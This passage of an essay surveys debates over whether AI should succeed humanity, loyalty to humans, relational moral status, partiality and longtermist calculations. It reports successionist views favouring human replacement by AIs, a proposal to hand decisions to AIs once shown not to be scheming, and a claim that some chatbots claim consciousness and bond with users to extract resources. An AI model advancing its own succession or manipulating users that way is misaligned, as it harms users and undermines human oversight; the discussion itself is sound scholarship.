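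The critic added that Soares had not understood opponents such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton. According to the critic, these opponents think that keeping human values dominant for ever would require a slave society of AIs, that people today have benefited because their ancestors' values did not last, and that Soares's sterile futures are unrealistic. Everyone in the dispute accepts that an artificial mind could matter, so they disagree mostly about what AIs will be like.

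### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes replacing humanity with AIs, even ones that would live better lives than ours. She concedes that a definition of value requiring "biological meat-humans" would be hard to justify, but says her objection never depended on one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not agree to have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to replacing humanity on the same grounds.

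Panickssery is concerned with descent and consent, which silicon could in principle preserve, so her view is not carbon chauvinism. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She would object if the apes had raised llamas for meat and the llamas had grown wise, peacefully sterilised the apes and inherited the planet. She thinks she might accept a flawless simulation in which her family and all their descendants lived equally real lives at high speed and then repopulated the world.

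One reader replied that he had an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and worked hard to suppress it. He is right that having a drive is not the same as endorsing it. Another reader distinguished urges that undermine our other aims from urges that don't, and love of one's family is usually in the second group. The first reader answered that a preference for humans does undermine other aims, because it could leave no room for sentient AIs. A reader of a related essay raised the more awkward problem that if every group may favour its own, an AI may favour AIs, and humans could not complain that it was being unfair.

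Panickssery also worries about AI that works as its designers hope. Most people might decide, after long reflection, that having a child without genetic or technological enhancement is a form of abuse, and an AI that follows humanity's considered values might then forbid it. She thinks many supposedly positive futures would take decisions away from people with unusual values.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known philosophical defence of loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. He argued that humans are important to us, and that someone's being human can be a reason to help her even without proof that humans are superior. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until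 they remove us. Williams thought that if a human agreed with the aliens and offered to help them, the only question left to ask him would be which side he was on.

The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about his race. Williams replied that racists rarely treat race as a reason by itself. When challenged, they usually claim that the people they despise are stupid, lazy or dangerous, which evidence can refute. Those who value humans as humans make no such claim. Peter Singer was unconvinced, and pointed out that in wars and ethnic conflicts, people ask "which side are you on?" to make anyone who questions the struggle look like a traitor.

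Williams's reply works against a racist who relies on false beliefs, but not against one who admits that other races are his equals and wants his own to prevail anyway. A better answer is that racism harms people who already exist, while a decision not to build humanity's successors harms no existing machine. This defence weakens once conscious AIs exist. Loyalty to humans might still justify saving a human before an AI, as a father may save his own daughter before another child, but it would not justify enslaving AIs.

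### The worthy successor

Successionists think AI should replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a 2015 argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a term that likens favouring humans to racism and sexism. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly have it, instead of humanity, decide the future path of life. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.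 He compared it to a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether AI might carry it further.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to merge. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because developers had trained AIs on human writing, and he was content "on the cosmic level".

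Faggella's torch image does not support human extinction, because a torch can light another and keep burning. To justify extinction, a successionist has to show that the successors would be conscious, that their lives would be better than ours, that humans could not live alongside them, and that the gain would outweigh the claims of everyone who wants to go on living or have children. Substrate neutrality helps only to establish that the successors' lives would count. The AI researcher's remark does not rely on substrate neutrality, since the remark would apply equally to a machine that feels nothing.

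Samuel's account is good evidence that some people at leading AI companies hold these views, but an event about worthy successors attracts people who like the idea. She writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", while the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the preamble to an event in New Orleans, refers to "an influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. Both are campaigning against the idea to some degree, and neither says how many people hold it. Samuel wants a bolder humanism. She considers Pope Leo's answer, that people must "remain profoundly human", inadequate because humans have always changed themselves.

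People also use the word "successor" for very different hopes. The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in Faggella's podcast series, applies the word to a civilisation. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists focus too much on people who want newly built AIs to displace us. According to Torres, many influential technologists reject that outcome but want humans to turn themselves into digital posthumans, who would then supplant the biological species. Some of them hope that ordinary humans would live on beside the posthumans, but Torres finds this implausible because we would be useless to them and would use up resources.

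That prediction may be right, but it assumes that posthumans would care nothing for weaker creatures, which is what Soares and his critic disagreed about. It also cannot show what anyone intends. Torres names Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Amodei wrote that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks.

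Short public remarks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Many readers concluded that Musk now wanted machines to replace people, eleven years after Page had reportedly called him a speciesist for resisting the idea. But Musk did not say in the post what would happen to people after superintelligence spread.

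A more careful argument is that humans should give up power but not their lives. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes transferring most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their minds for good reasons. The transfer should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and they have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human leaders, and guesses that a future not guided by any moral view would be less than a tenth as valuable as one guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views.

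Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that human control would probably disenfranchise far more beings, because digital minds could vastly outnumber humans. One way to transfer power would be to give those minds political rights and let them outvote us, which Bentham's Bulldog considers fully in keeping with the liberal tradition. Bostrom and Shulman's warning about mass-produced voters applies here, since whoever controls a company that can create a billion citizens in an afternoon can win the election. Bentham's Bulldog also counts the interests of minds that do not yet exist and that we need not create, although on a person-affecting view they lose nothing if nobody makes them.

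### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, tries to explain its appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He treats ideas as things that mutate, compete and spread, whether or not they are true. An idea can spread because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build powerful AI know the argument that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this by making the builder a hero and the loss of humanity a kind of progress.

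Kulveit thinks people build the idea from older ones. They extend the case against racism and cruelty to animals until defending humanity looks like bigotry. They describe AIs as our children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he called future machines "mind children", or they say that AI's triumph is inevitable. Kulveit adds that some AI chatbots now spread related ideas, because claiming to be conscious and forming bonds with users helps chatbots get resources from them.

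None of this refutes successionism, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether it is true. People can believe a true thing because it comforts them, as a widow might believe a doctor who correctly tells her that her husband felt no pain. This kind of explanation doesn't affect the arguments themselves, but it can weaken one kind of evidence, since the enthusiasm of AI researchers counts for less if they would be enthusiastic whether or not successionism were true.

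The method can also be used against almost any belief. One commenter said someone could write a very similar essay about concern for AI safety, and objected to diagnosing opponents before answering them. Kulveit replied that he had partly similar worries about the spread of ideas about doom. Panickssery's preference is even easier to explain this way, because natural selection favours creatures that want descendants, but that explanation does not refute her either.

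Kulveit puts his arguments against successionism in an appendix. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also argues that humans do not yet understand consciousness or value, and that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things whose worth we have not grasped. Both objections hold even if silicon minds can matter as much as human ones. He also appeals to the ancestors who struggled so that we could exist, but this argument is weaker because many of them would also have been horrified by religious freedom.

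### Moral standing without an inner property

Almost everyone in these disputes assumes that a machine's moral standing depends on something inside it, such as consciousness. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) want to stop looking for such a property. They build on the philosophers David Gunkel, who argues that the search for properties that confer moral standing has failed, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that moral status grows out of social practices. We attribute feelings to animals because they share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems, but Pasandi and Pasandi argue that we have no such grounds with computers. Rules that wait for proof of consciousness will therefore ignore what happens between people and machines in the meantime.

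They propose that regulators assess the relationships a system creates and grant moral consideration in degrees, but they don't claim that current AI is conscious. One of their cases is Replika, an app that provides artificial companions. Italian regulators banned it in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief, and researchers at Harvard Business School later found that users' mental health suffered when the company changed its companions' personalities. Another case is a lawsuit against Character.ai by the family of a fourteen-year-old who died after extended conversations with a chatbot.

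These cases are strong evidence that companies can hurt people through machines those people are attached to. They would justify regulation even if the machines had no moral standing. Defenders of a relational account still have to explain why a user's attachment creates a duty to the companion software as well as to the user.

Pasandi and Pasandi also argue, following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that there is no consciousness without a body, but they count data centres, energy grids and chat windows as an AI's body. Under this definition every working computer has a body, so their argument does not support the view that only living flesh can feel. The definition also leaves out the hunger, injury and death that some people think make feeling possible.

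Relational accounts appeal to traditions in which people owe things to one another as kin, neighbours or members of a congregation. Such a community could explain why a newborn belongs to it and a chatbot does not without measuring the intelligence of either. But if moral standing depended entirely on relationships, an isolated being would have none, and neither would the many people in history whom everyone around them refused to acknowledge. Warren avoids this by holding that a being's own capacities secure its status and that relationships can only add to it. Without some such limit, a company could also raise its product's moral standing by making customers more attached to it.

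## Arguments about strangers, future people and special ties

Warren's rule about babies and pets is that relationships can add to a being's status but cannot reduce it. Most defenders of partiality believe something close to this about people. They think a stranger's life is worth as much as their daughter's, but that they owe their daughter more. Someone who thinks the stranger's life is worth less holds a harsher view. Both would give the last seat in a lifeboat to their daughter, but they would disagree if they had no tie to anyone in the water. A coastguard who believes in equal worth picks up the nearest swimmer, while one who thinks foreigners are worth less has a reason to rescue compatriots first.

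### From a pond to the distant future

Singer made the best-known case for ignoring distance in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argued that a man who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if he muddies his clothes, because people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The principle makes no exception for distance, so it applies equally to people in rich countries who could pay for famine relief.

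Opponents can point out that the man at the pond is the only person who can help and can see whether he has succeeded, whereas millions could answer a famine appeal and some of the money may not reach the people who need it. These differences affect what a donor should do, but they don't make the distant child's life less valuable. A more important limit is that Singer's example compares a nearby stranger with a distant one, so it doesn't show what the man should do if his own daughter is drowning in the pond too.

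The argument about time has the same form. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would today, and the person who left the glass cannot excuse himself by saying that the child had not been born yet.

Strong longtermism needs a further argument, because Parfit's child will exist, but most of the enormous population that longtermists count will exist only if humanity survives and spreads. Someone with a person-affecting view can condemn leaving the broken glass and still see no loss if those people never exist.

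Karl Popper accepted that all generations have an equal right to consideration, but thought our immediate duties were to the present generation and the next. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay for effective altruists, opens with his warning that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". The essayist agrees with longtermists that future people matter, but distrusts their calculations because nobody gets feedback on whether a speculative project has improved the far future, and one guess about the size of the future population can decide the result.

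### What a relationship adds

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has defended both permissions and duties to favour some people over others. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he argued for an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than an impartial sum would. If a violinist may give her own interests ten times the weight of other people's, she may keep an hour for practice unless giving it up would do others more than ten times as much good as practising would do her. She may also give up the hour, since the prerogative does not oblige her to favour herself.

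In a 1997 essay, "Relationships and Responsibilities", he went further and argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. If a man claims to value his friendship with Omar but answers Omar's call for help exactly as he would anyone else's, he doesn't value the friendship in that way. Bernard Williams had made a related point about a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought the man has "one thought too many" if he first checks that morality allows him to choose his wife.

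These arguments don't require the wife's life to be worth more than the stranger's. Scheffler accepts that people have equal worth but denies that we have the same duties to everyone. His point about valuing does not show how strong the extra duties are. A gangster could also use it to justify loyalty to his gang, so Scheffler limits it to relationships that people have good reason to value.

He also takes seriously the objection that special duties further advantage people who already belong to fortunate groups, which he calls the distributive objection. Suppose a few countries earn most of the income from AI and their citizens look after one another first. A pensioner in San Francisco then has rich neighbours and a claim on their loyalty, while a farmer in Chad has neither. This can happen even if nobody thinks the farmer's life is worth less.

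### Concern by degrees

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns partiality into a formula. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks Scheffler treats partiality as a concession, a moral "hall pass", when it is really what rational concern looks like. In his theory, a person's identity is a pattern of memories, values and relationships, and other people carry parts of it. She judges an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing, w, by its connectedness to her pattern, c, and adding up the results:

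S = Σ c × w

An egoist gives herself a c of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives the same c to every being that can feel. Hendrycks wants something in between, and suggests measuring how much of the pattern each being holds and dividing the credit for each piece equally among everyone who holds it. Suppose a woman's pattern has ten equally large pieces, and she shares four of them with her sister and none with anyone else. The sister gets half the credit for those four, so her c is 0.2 and the woman's own is 0.8. Pieces that billions of people hold, such as a common language, add almost nothing to anyone's share.

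On this account, a parent who saves her own child before two strangers has made no mistake. In his illustrative estimates, Hendrycks gives a stranger from the same culture about twelve times the weight of a foreign one. He gives an only child a weight of 0.085 and all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together 0.0049, about a seventeenth as much. But a parent who followed these weights and ignored indirect effects would save her child rather than all of those foreign strangers. Few parents would do this, even among those who would choose their child over two strangers.

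Hendrycks calls the inputs informed guesses and expects conscience and social disapproval to stop people from harming strangers. But better inputs might not solve the problem, because the weights of all existing beings must add up to 1. Billions of strangers therefore have to share whatever weight is left after the person and those close to her are counted.

Hendrycks also gives future people less weight. He quotes a 2019 paper in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote that short-run effects often act as little more than "tie-breakers". He replies that information degrades as people pass it on, so connectedness falls over time without anyone having to choose a discount rate. In his view, we have strong duties to our grandchildren, who will still carry much of our pattern, but people a million years from now will be "moral strangers".

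Hendrycks relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that shows only that passing a message along cannot add information about the original, which still allows for perfect copying. A community that copies its scriptures letter by letter and teaches them to every child could preserve part of its pattern for thousands of years, so its members might have reason to look much further ahead than he suggests.

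Large populations also count for little in his theory. Suppose M newcomers join a town of N people, and all they share with the residents is what the residents already have in common. All N + M people now split the credit for what they have in common. The newcomers' portion is M/(N + M), which stays below 1 however many arrive, and the residents lose whatever credit the newcomers gain. If the newcomers are less happy than the residents, the town's total falls.

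Hendrycks uses this result to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. But the result also applies to newcomers who are very happy but slightly less so than the residents. By this measure, the town would be better off without them unless their other ties to it compensated for this.

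Eigenism departs further from equality than Scheffler's view does. Hendrycks writes that individuals carry the most moral weight for a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. The community's policies can therefore give two equally happy citizens unequal weight, which is incompatible with the egalitarian commitment even within a single town. Hendrycks does not rank people's worth from a neutral standpoint, because he rejects that standpoint as a guide to decisions.

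### Ordered love

Christian writers argued that people owe more to some than to others long before anyone expressed the idea as a formula. Augustine wrote that people should love everyone equally but, since they cannot help everyone, should attend most to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to them. He compared this to drawing lots between two people in equal need, where the winner gets help without being more deserving. Thomas Aquinas went further, arguing that people should love their relatives more as well as help them first. But he allowed exceptions, such as helping a stranger in extreme need before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent.

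US Vice President JD Vance, who is Catholic, appealed to this tradition by its Latin name, *ordo amoris*, in a television interview in January 2025. The Jesuit magazine America (2025) reports that he listed family, neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and then said "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". He was accusing Democrats of putting migrants' needs before citizens', according to Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025).

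Pope Francis (2025) wrote to the American bishops on 10 February about the government's programme of mass deportations (*Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*). He told them that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people and groups. He said that Christians discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan and on a fraternity open to everyone. He did not name Vance, but the magazine *America* reported that some sources in Rome read the passage as a direct response to him.

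Vance and Francis disagreed more clearly about duties than about people's worth. Vance's quoted words do not imply that foreigners' lives are worth less, and Francis affirmed both equal dignity and a nation's right to defend itself and regulate migration. Vance might have meant that people should meet their family's needs before helping others, or that a family's comforts come before a stranger's survival. Aquinas gives some support to the first idea but none to the second.

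Francis also rejected the picture of love as starting with the self and spreading outwards. Lecky and Singer used the same picture to describe moral progress, so the pope's objection applies to some cosmopolitans as well as to Vance. The parable of the Good Samaritan, which Francis cited, does not settle how much distance matters, because the Samaritan crossed an ethnic and religious boundary to help the wounded man but found him on the road he was already travelling.

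Two weeks before that letter, the Vatican had applied its teaching on equal dignity to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments. The note bases a person's worth on her creation in the image of God, whatever her skills or achievements, so unborn children and unconscious patients have the same dignity as anyone else. Hendrycks, by contrast, writes that a person with severe dementia may seem like a distant relative of her former self. The note also says that AI should serve "the common good of the entire human family" and calls it "a tool, not a person". So Catholic teaching accepts the egalitarian and cosmopolitan commitments and leaves room for special duties, but it does not treat present AI as a member of the moral community.

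Pope Leo XIV has since made AI the subject of an encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

### Duties to fellow citizens

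Public officials have special duties because citizens give them power to use on their behalf. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into pleasure far more intense than any human's. He argues that a utilitarian would have to say yes if the pleasure outweighed the loss, but that the mayor would be betraying her city. Most people would probably say she should keep the parks. That doesn't show that Chicagoans matter more than the AI, just as a trustee may not give an orphan's inheritance to a needier child even though the orphan's life is worth no more.

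The philosopher Robert Goodin explains duties to compatriots in a similar way. He argues that everyone has duties to all human beings, and that states are a convenient way of dividing up the work, as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If a patient's doctor disappears, the other doctors have to take over. David Miller, a defender of nationality, also accepts that all people have equal worth, but he gives national ties more weight. He thinks they can be valuable in themselves and create real extra duties, alongside duties to protect everyone's basic rights.

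The disagreement between Goodin and Miller would matter if one country controlled an AI that produced most of the world's wealth. Other governments might then be unable to look after their own citizens, and Goodin's reason for putting compatriots first would weaken. Miller could still defend some priority for compatriots once everyone's basic rights were secure.

Ranking nations or races by worth is a different view, and its supporters have included critics of nationalism such as Huxley.

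### Descendants, ancestors and the long future

People who put their own family or nation first may still care about its future centuries from now. In Deuteronomy, Moses extends Israel's covenant to people who are not present, and Jewish tradition understands these to include later generations. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. A nationalist who follows Burke may do little for poor people abroad but still oppose any policy that would leave his country weaker in 2200.

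The Confucian philosopher Mencius defended graded love. He thought strangers matter, since anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, but he rejected the demand to love a neighbour's baby as much as a brother's. He also considered failing to have descendants the worst breach of filial duty. The philosophers Marion Hourdequin and David Wong have since used Confucian ideas about relationships to explain duties between generations.

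Southern Africa's ethic of ubuntu, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons", also makes relationships central. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's version, human dignity rests on the capacity for community, so people can owe more to those close to them even though strangers have equal dignity. Kevin Behrens argued in 2012 that African thought supports strong duties to future people, partly through gratitude to the ancestors who preserved the land. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought the most pressing duty to those ancestors was to leave the land in good condition for posterity. Behrens and Wiredu had the environment in mind, and their arguments for passing on an inheritance do not obviously support creating as many people as possible.

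In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill quotes the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, which instructs leaders to keep coming generations in view. An English version from 1916 describes them as the unborn of the "future Nation". This long-term duty to one's own people is narrower than MacAskill's concern for everyone. But the boundary is open, because the Great Law allows outsiders who accept the peace to shelter under its tree.

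Kinship can also include machines. In "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), Jason Edward Lewis and three other Indigenous writers and artists use Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas to ask how people might bring AI into their circle of relationships. These traditions can count animals, places and even stones as kin, so favoring kin can be compatible with substrate neutrality.

Concern for a family line also tends to widen with time. If generations are thirty years apart, a woman's tenth-generation descendant will live about three centuries from now and may have as many as 1,024 ancestors in the woman's generation, many of whom she would call strangers or foreigners. She cannot protect her distant descendants without also protecting the descendants of those strangers. Her own connection also weakens, since she contributes only about a thousandth of that descendant's ancestry.

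Scheffler argues that concern for posterity underlies many activities that seem unrelated to it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that humanity has become infertile, though nobody dies early. He conjectures that many people would lose interest in cancer research, political reform and perhaps even art and scholarship, because they had assumed that others would carry these activities on. In this respect, he argues, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Susan Wolf suggests in reply that people might find new reasons to comfort one another and make the most of the time left. Scheffler's conjecture is untested, and his evidence for it is mainly how readers respond to the story.

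In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler bases concern for future generations on love of humanity, attachment to what we already value, our own interests and a form of reciprocity. None of these requires us to think that possible people have a claim to exist. A reader persuaded by his argument will want humanity to survive, but may see no need for it to fill the galaxy.

Partial and impartial people can therefore support the same precautions against an AI catastrophe for different reasons, and *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calls for an overlapping consensus of this kind. They may still disagree about costly projects with a tiny chance of helping the far future, and they will not always agree on methods. For example, two governments that each want their own citizens' descendants to lead the world may both decide to build dangerous AI quickly.

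### Is partiality a bias?

A bias is a departure from a standard that ought to apply. A judge who gives her son a lighter sentence is biased because her office requires her to treat defendants alike. She violates no such standard when she reads to her son at bedtime and not to the defendants' children. Calling all partiality a bias assumes that the courtroom standard also applies at home, which Scheffler denies.

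Some impartialists try to explain partiality instead of condemning it. Parents usually know their children well and care for them reliably, so a world in which parents put their own children first may be better for all children. But this explanation makes parents' duty to their own children depend on a fact that could change. If an AI became a better carer than most parents, parents would have less reason under this explanation to raise their own children, and many would take that as proof that the explanation gets their reason wrong.

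Thinkers in China and India argued for impartiality many centuries ago, although defenders of partiality sometimes reply that it is only the ideal of the modern secular West. In the fifth century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued that people should care for other families and states as they do for their own. He said that even an opponent of impartial care, leaving on a dangerous journey, would entrust his family to a friend who practised it. The example shows why a partial man benefits from other people's impartiality, but it doesn't show that he should become impartial himself. The Buddhist monk Shantideva, writing in India around the eighth century, asked what made his own suffering special when everyone wants to avoid pain.

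The reply is stronger against one form of impartiality, in which a neutral observer adds up welfare across all places and times. That method owes much to British utilitarians, and the philosopher Alice Crary has attacked effective altruists for relying on a similar standpoint. But a method's origin and popularity do not show whether it is sound. Partial duties also come from particular traditions, and their defenders do not see that as a reason to drop them.

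The political philosopher Brian Barry separated two demands that both sides often confuse: that individuals be impartial in their daily choices, and that the rules everyone lives under be acceptable to people with different loyalties and beliefs. The second demand has more force for someone choosing the goals of a very powerful AI, because she is deciding for other people's children as well as her own. Even a devoted mother has reason to want impartial rules if a stranger might write them. But rules that are impartial between families can still let each family put its own children first.

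## Calculations that change with the scope of concern

Suppose a government is considering a policy that would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9. An official can calculate the policy's value by multiplying the number of lives that would be lost in an extinction by 0.01. But she first has to decide whose lives to include, and evidence about the danger can't determine that.

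### One policy, five circles

The policy will probably make no difference, but it has a one in a hundred chance of saving everyone's life. If she counts only the 340 million or so Americans, it saves 3.4 million lives in expectation. If she counts everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, the figure is 82 million.

A calculation that includes future people can use the estimates in Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". If the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives. If future minds run mainly on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives.

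| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected gain from a one-point cut | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 340 million | 3.4 million | |
| Everyone alive now | 8.2 billion | 82 million | 24 times |
| Future people on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 million times |
| Biological people in space | 10³² | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ times |
| Digital people | 10⁵² | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁰ times |

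Counting foreigners equally is the smallest step in the table, multiplying the value of the policy by 24. Counting people who may never exist multiplies it by more than a million, even if nobody leaves the earth. A nationalist who cares about his country's distant descendants can therefore reach a much larger number than a cosmopolitan who cares only about the living. If Americans remain about 4 per cent of humanity for a billion years, the nationalist gets about 4 trillion expected lives, some 50,000 times the cosmopolitan's 82 million.

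In the last row, counting digital minds adds a factor of 10²⁰. This factor comes from how many minds computers could run, since each digital life counts the same as a biological one. It also depends on where biological people are assumed to live. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* reports Bostrom's figures from *Superintelligence* (2014), which are at least 10³⁵ human lives without digital people and 10⁵⁸ with them, a factor of 10²³. But the lower figure assumes that biological people live on planets. In the same book, Bostrom estimates that large artificial habitats in space could raise the biological total to perhaps 10⁴³, which reduces the factor to 10¹⁵. Part of the increase attributed to digital minds therefore comes from assuming that biological people would use space less efficiently.

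Substrate neutrality produces none of these factors by itself, since on a person-affecting view the official's total stays at 82 million.

The last three rows also depend on the factual assumption that humanity, if it survives this danger, will survive all later ones. If it instead faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every later century, it can expect to last about a hundred centuries. At a billion lives a century, the future on Earth then holds about 100 billion lives. Even with the same people counted, the one-point cut would now save an expected billion lives, 100,000 times fewer than in the table.

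### When a small credence decides the sum

Suppose the official's credence, or degree of belief, that digital people matter is only one in a million. She would still add 10⁴⁴ lives to her total (10⁵⁰ multiplied by one in a million), a hundred trillion times the figure for biological people in space. Giving each digital person a millionth of a human being's weight has the same effect. Her credence would have to fall to about one in 10⁴² to bring the digital part of the sum down to the 82 million for people now alive, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain about a philosophical question.

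Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives, even if his digital estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right.

Many philosophers regard this as a reason to distrust the method. Bostrom himself had illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a fantastic reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always raise the reward until paying has the higher expected value.

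The official could ignore any probability below some threshold, but this has drawbacks too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive results. It may recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may permit someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The official can avoid the first result by rejecting the mugger's reasoning, but she must then accept one of the other two.

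A more practical objection is that nobody can measure such small effects. A research grant that might lower the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might just as easily raise the risk by that much, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. The calculation then multiplies the size of the future by an effect that could be good or bad. The future itself could also be bad, because a universe full of miserable digital minds would count as a loss. MacAskill thinks that, under moral uncertainty, suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness.

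Whether a computer can feel is a question about the world, and people routinely handle uncertainty about such questions by weighing outcomes by their probability. But whether possible people have any claim on us is a moral question, and if we add up the values that rival moral views assign to outcomes, the view with the largest numbers gets the most influence. One alternative is a "moral parliament", in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates have to bargain with one another. A view given a one-in-a-million chance of being right would win very few votes.

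The one-point cut is good whichever people are counted, since every row of the table is positive. The choice of whom to count matters when the policy has to be paid for. If paying for it took so much money from hospitals that 100 million people died, an official who counted only living people would reject the policy, because it saves only 82 million. An official who also counted future people would go ahead.

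### What ordinary government accounting supports

If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley call this problem "overshoot" in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Governments might, for example, raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build self-sustaining underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world. No democratic government could keep up such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley look for an argument that voters could accept.

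American agencies use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and pollution. They first estimate what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a range that started at $7 million.

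Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent existential risk from AI, a 3 per cent existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 17 per cent for the century and 1.85 per cent for a decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

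Their proposed package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end of the decade, discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

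Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure for the value of a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio exceeds 20.

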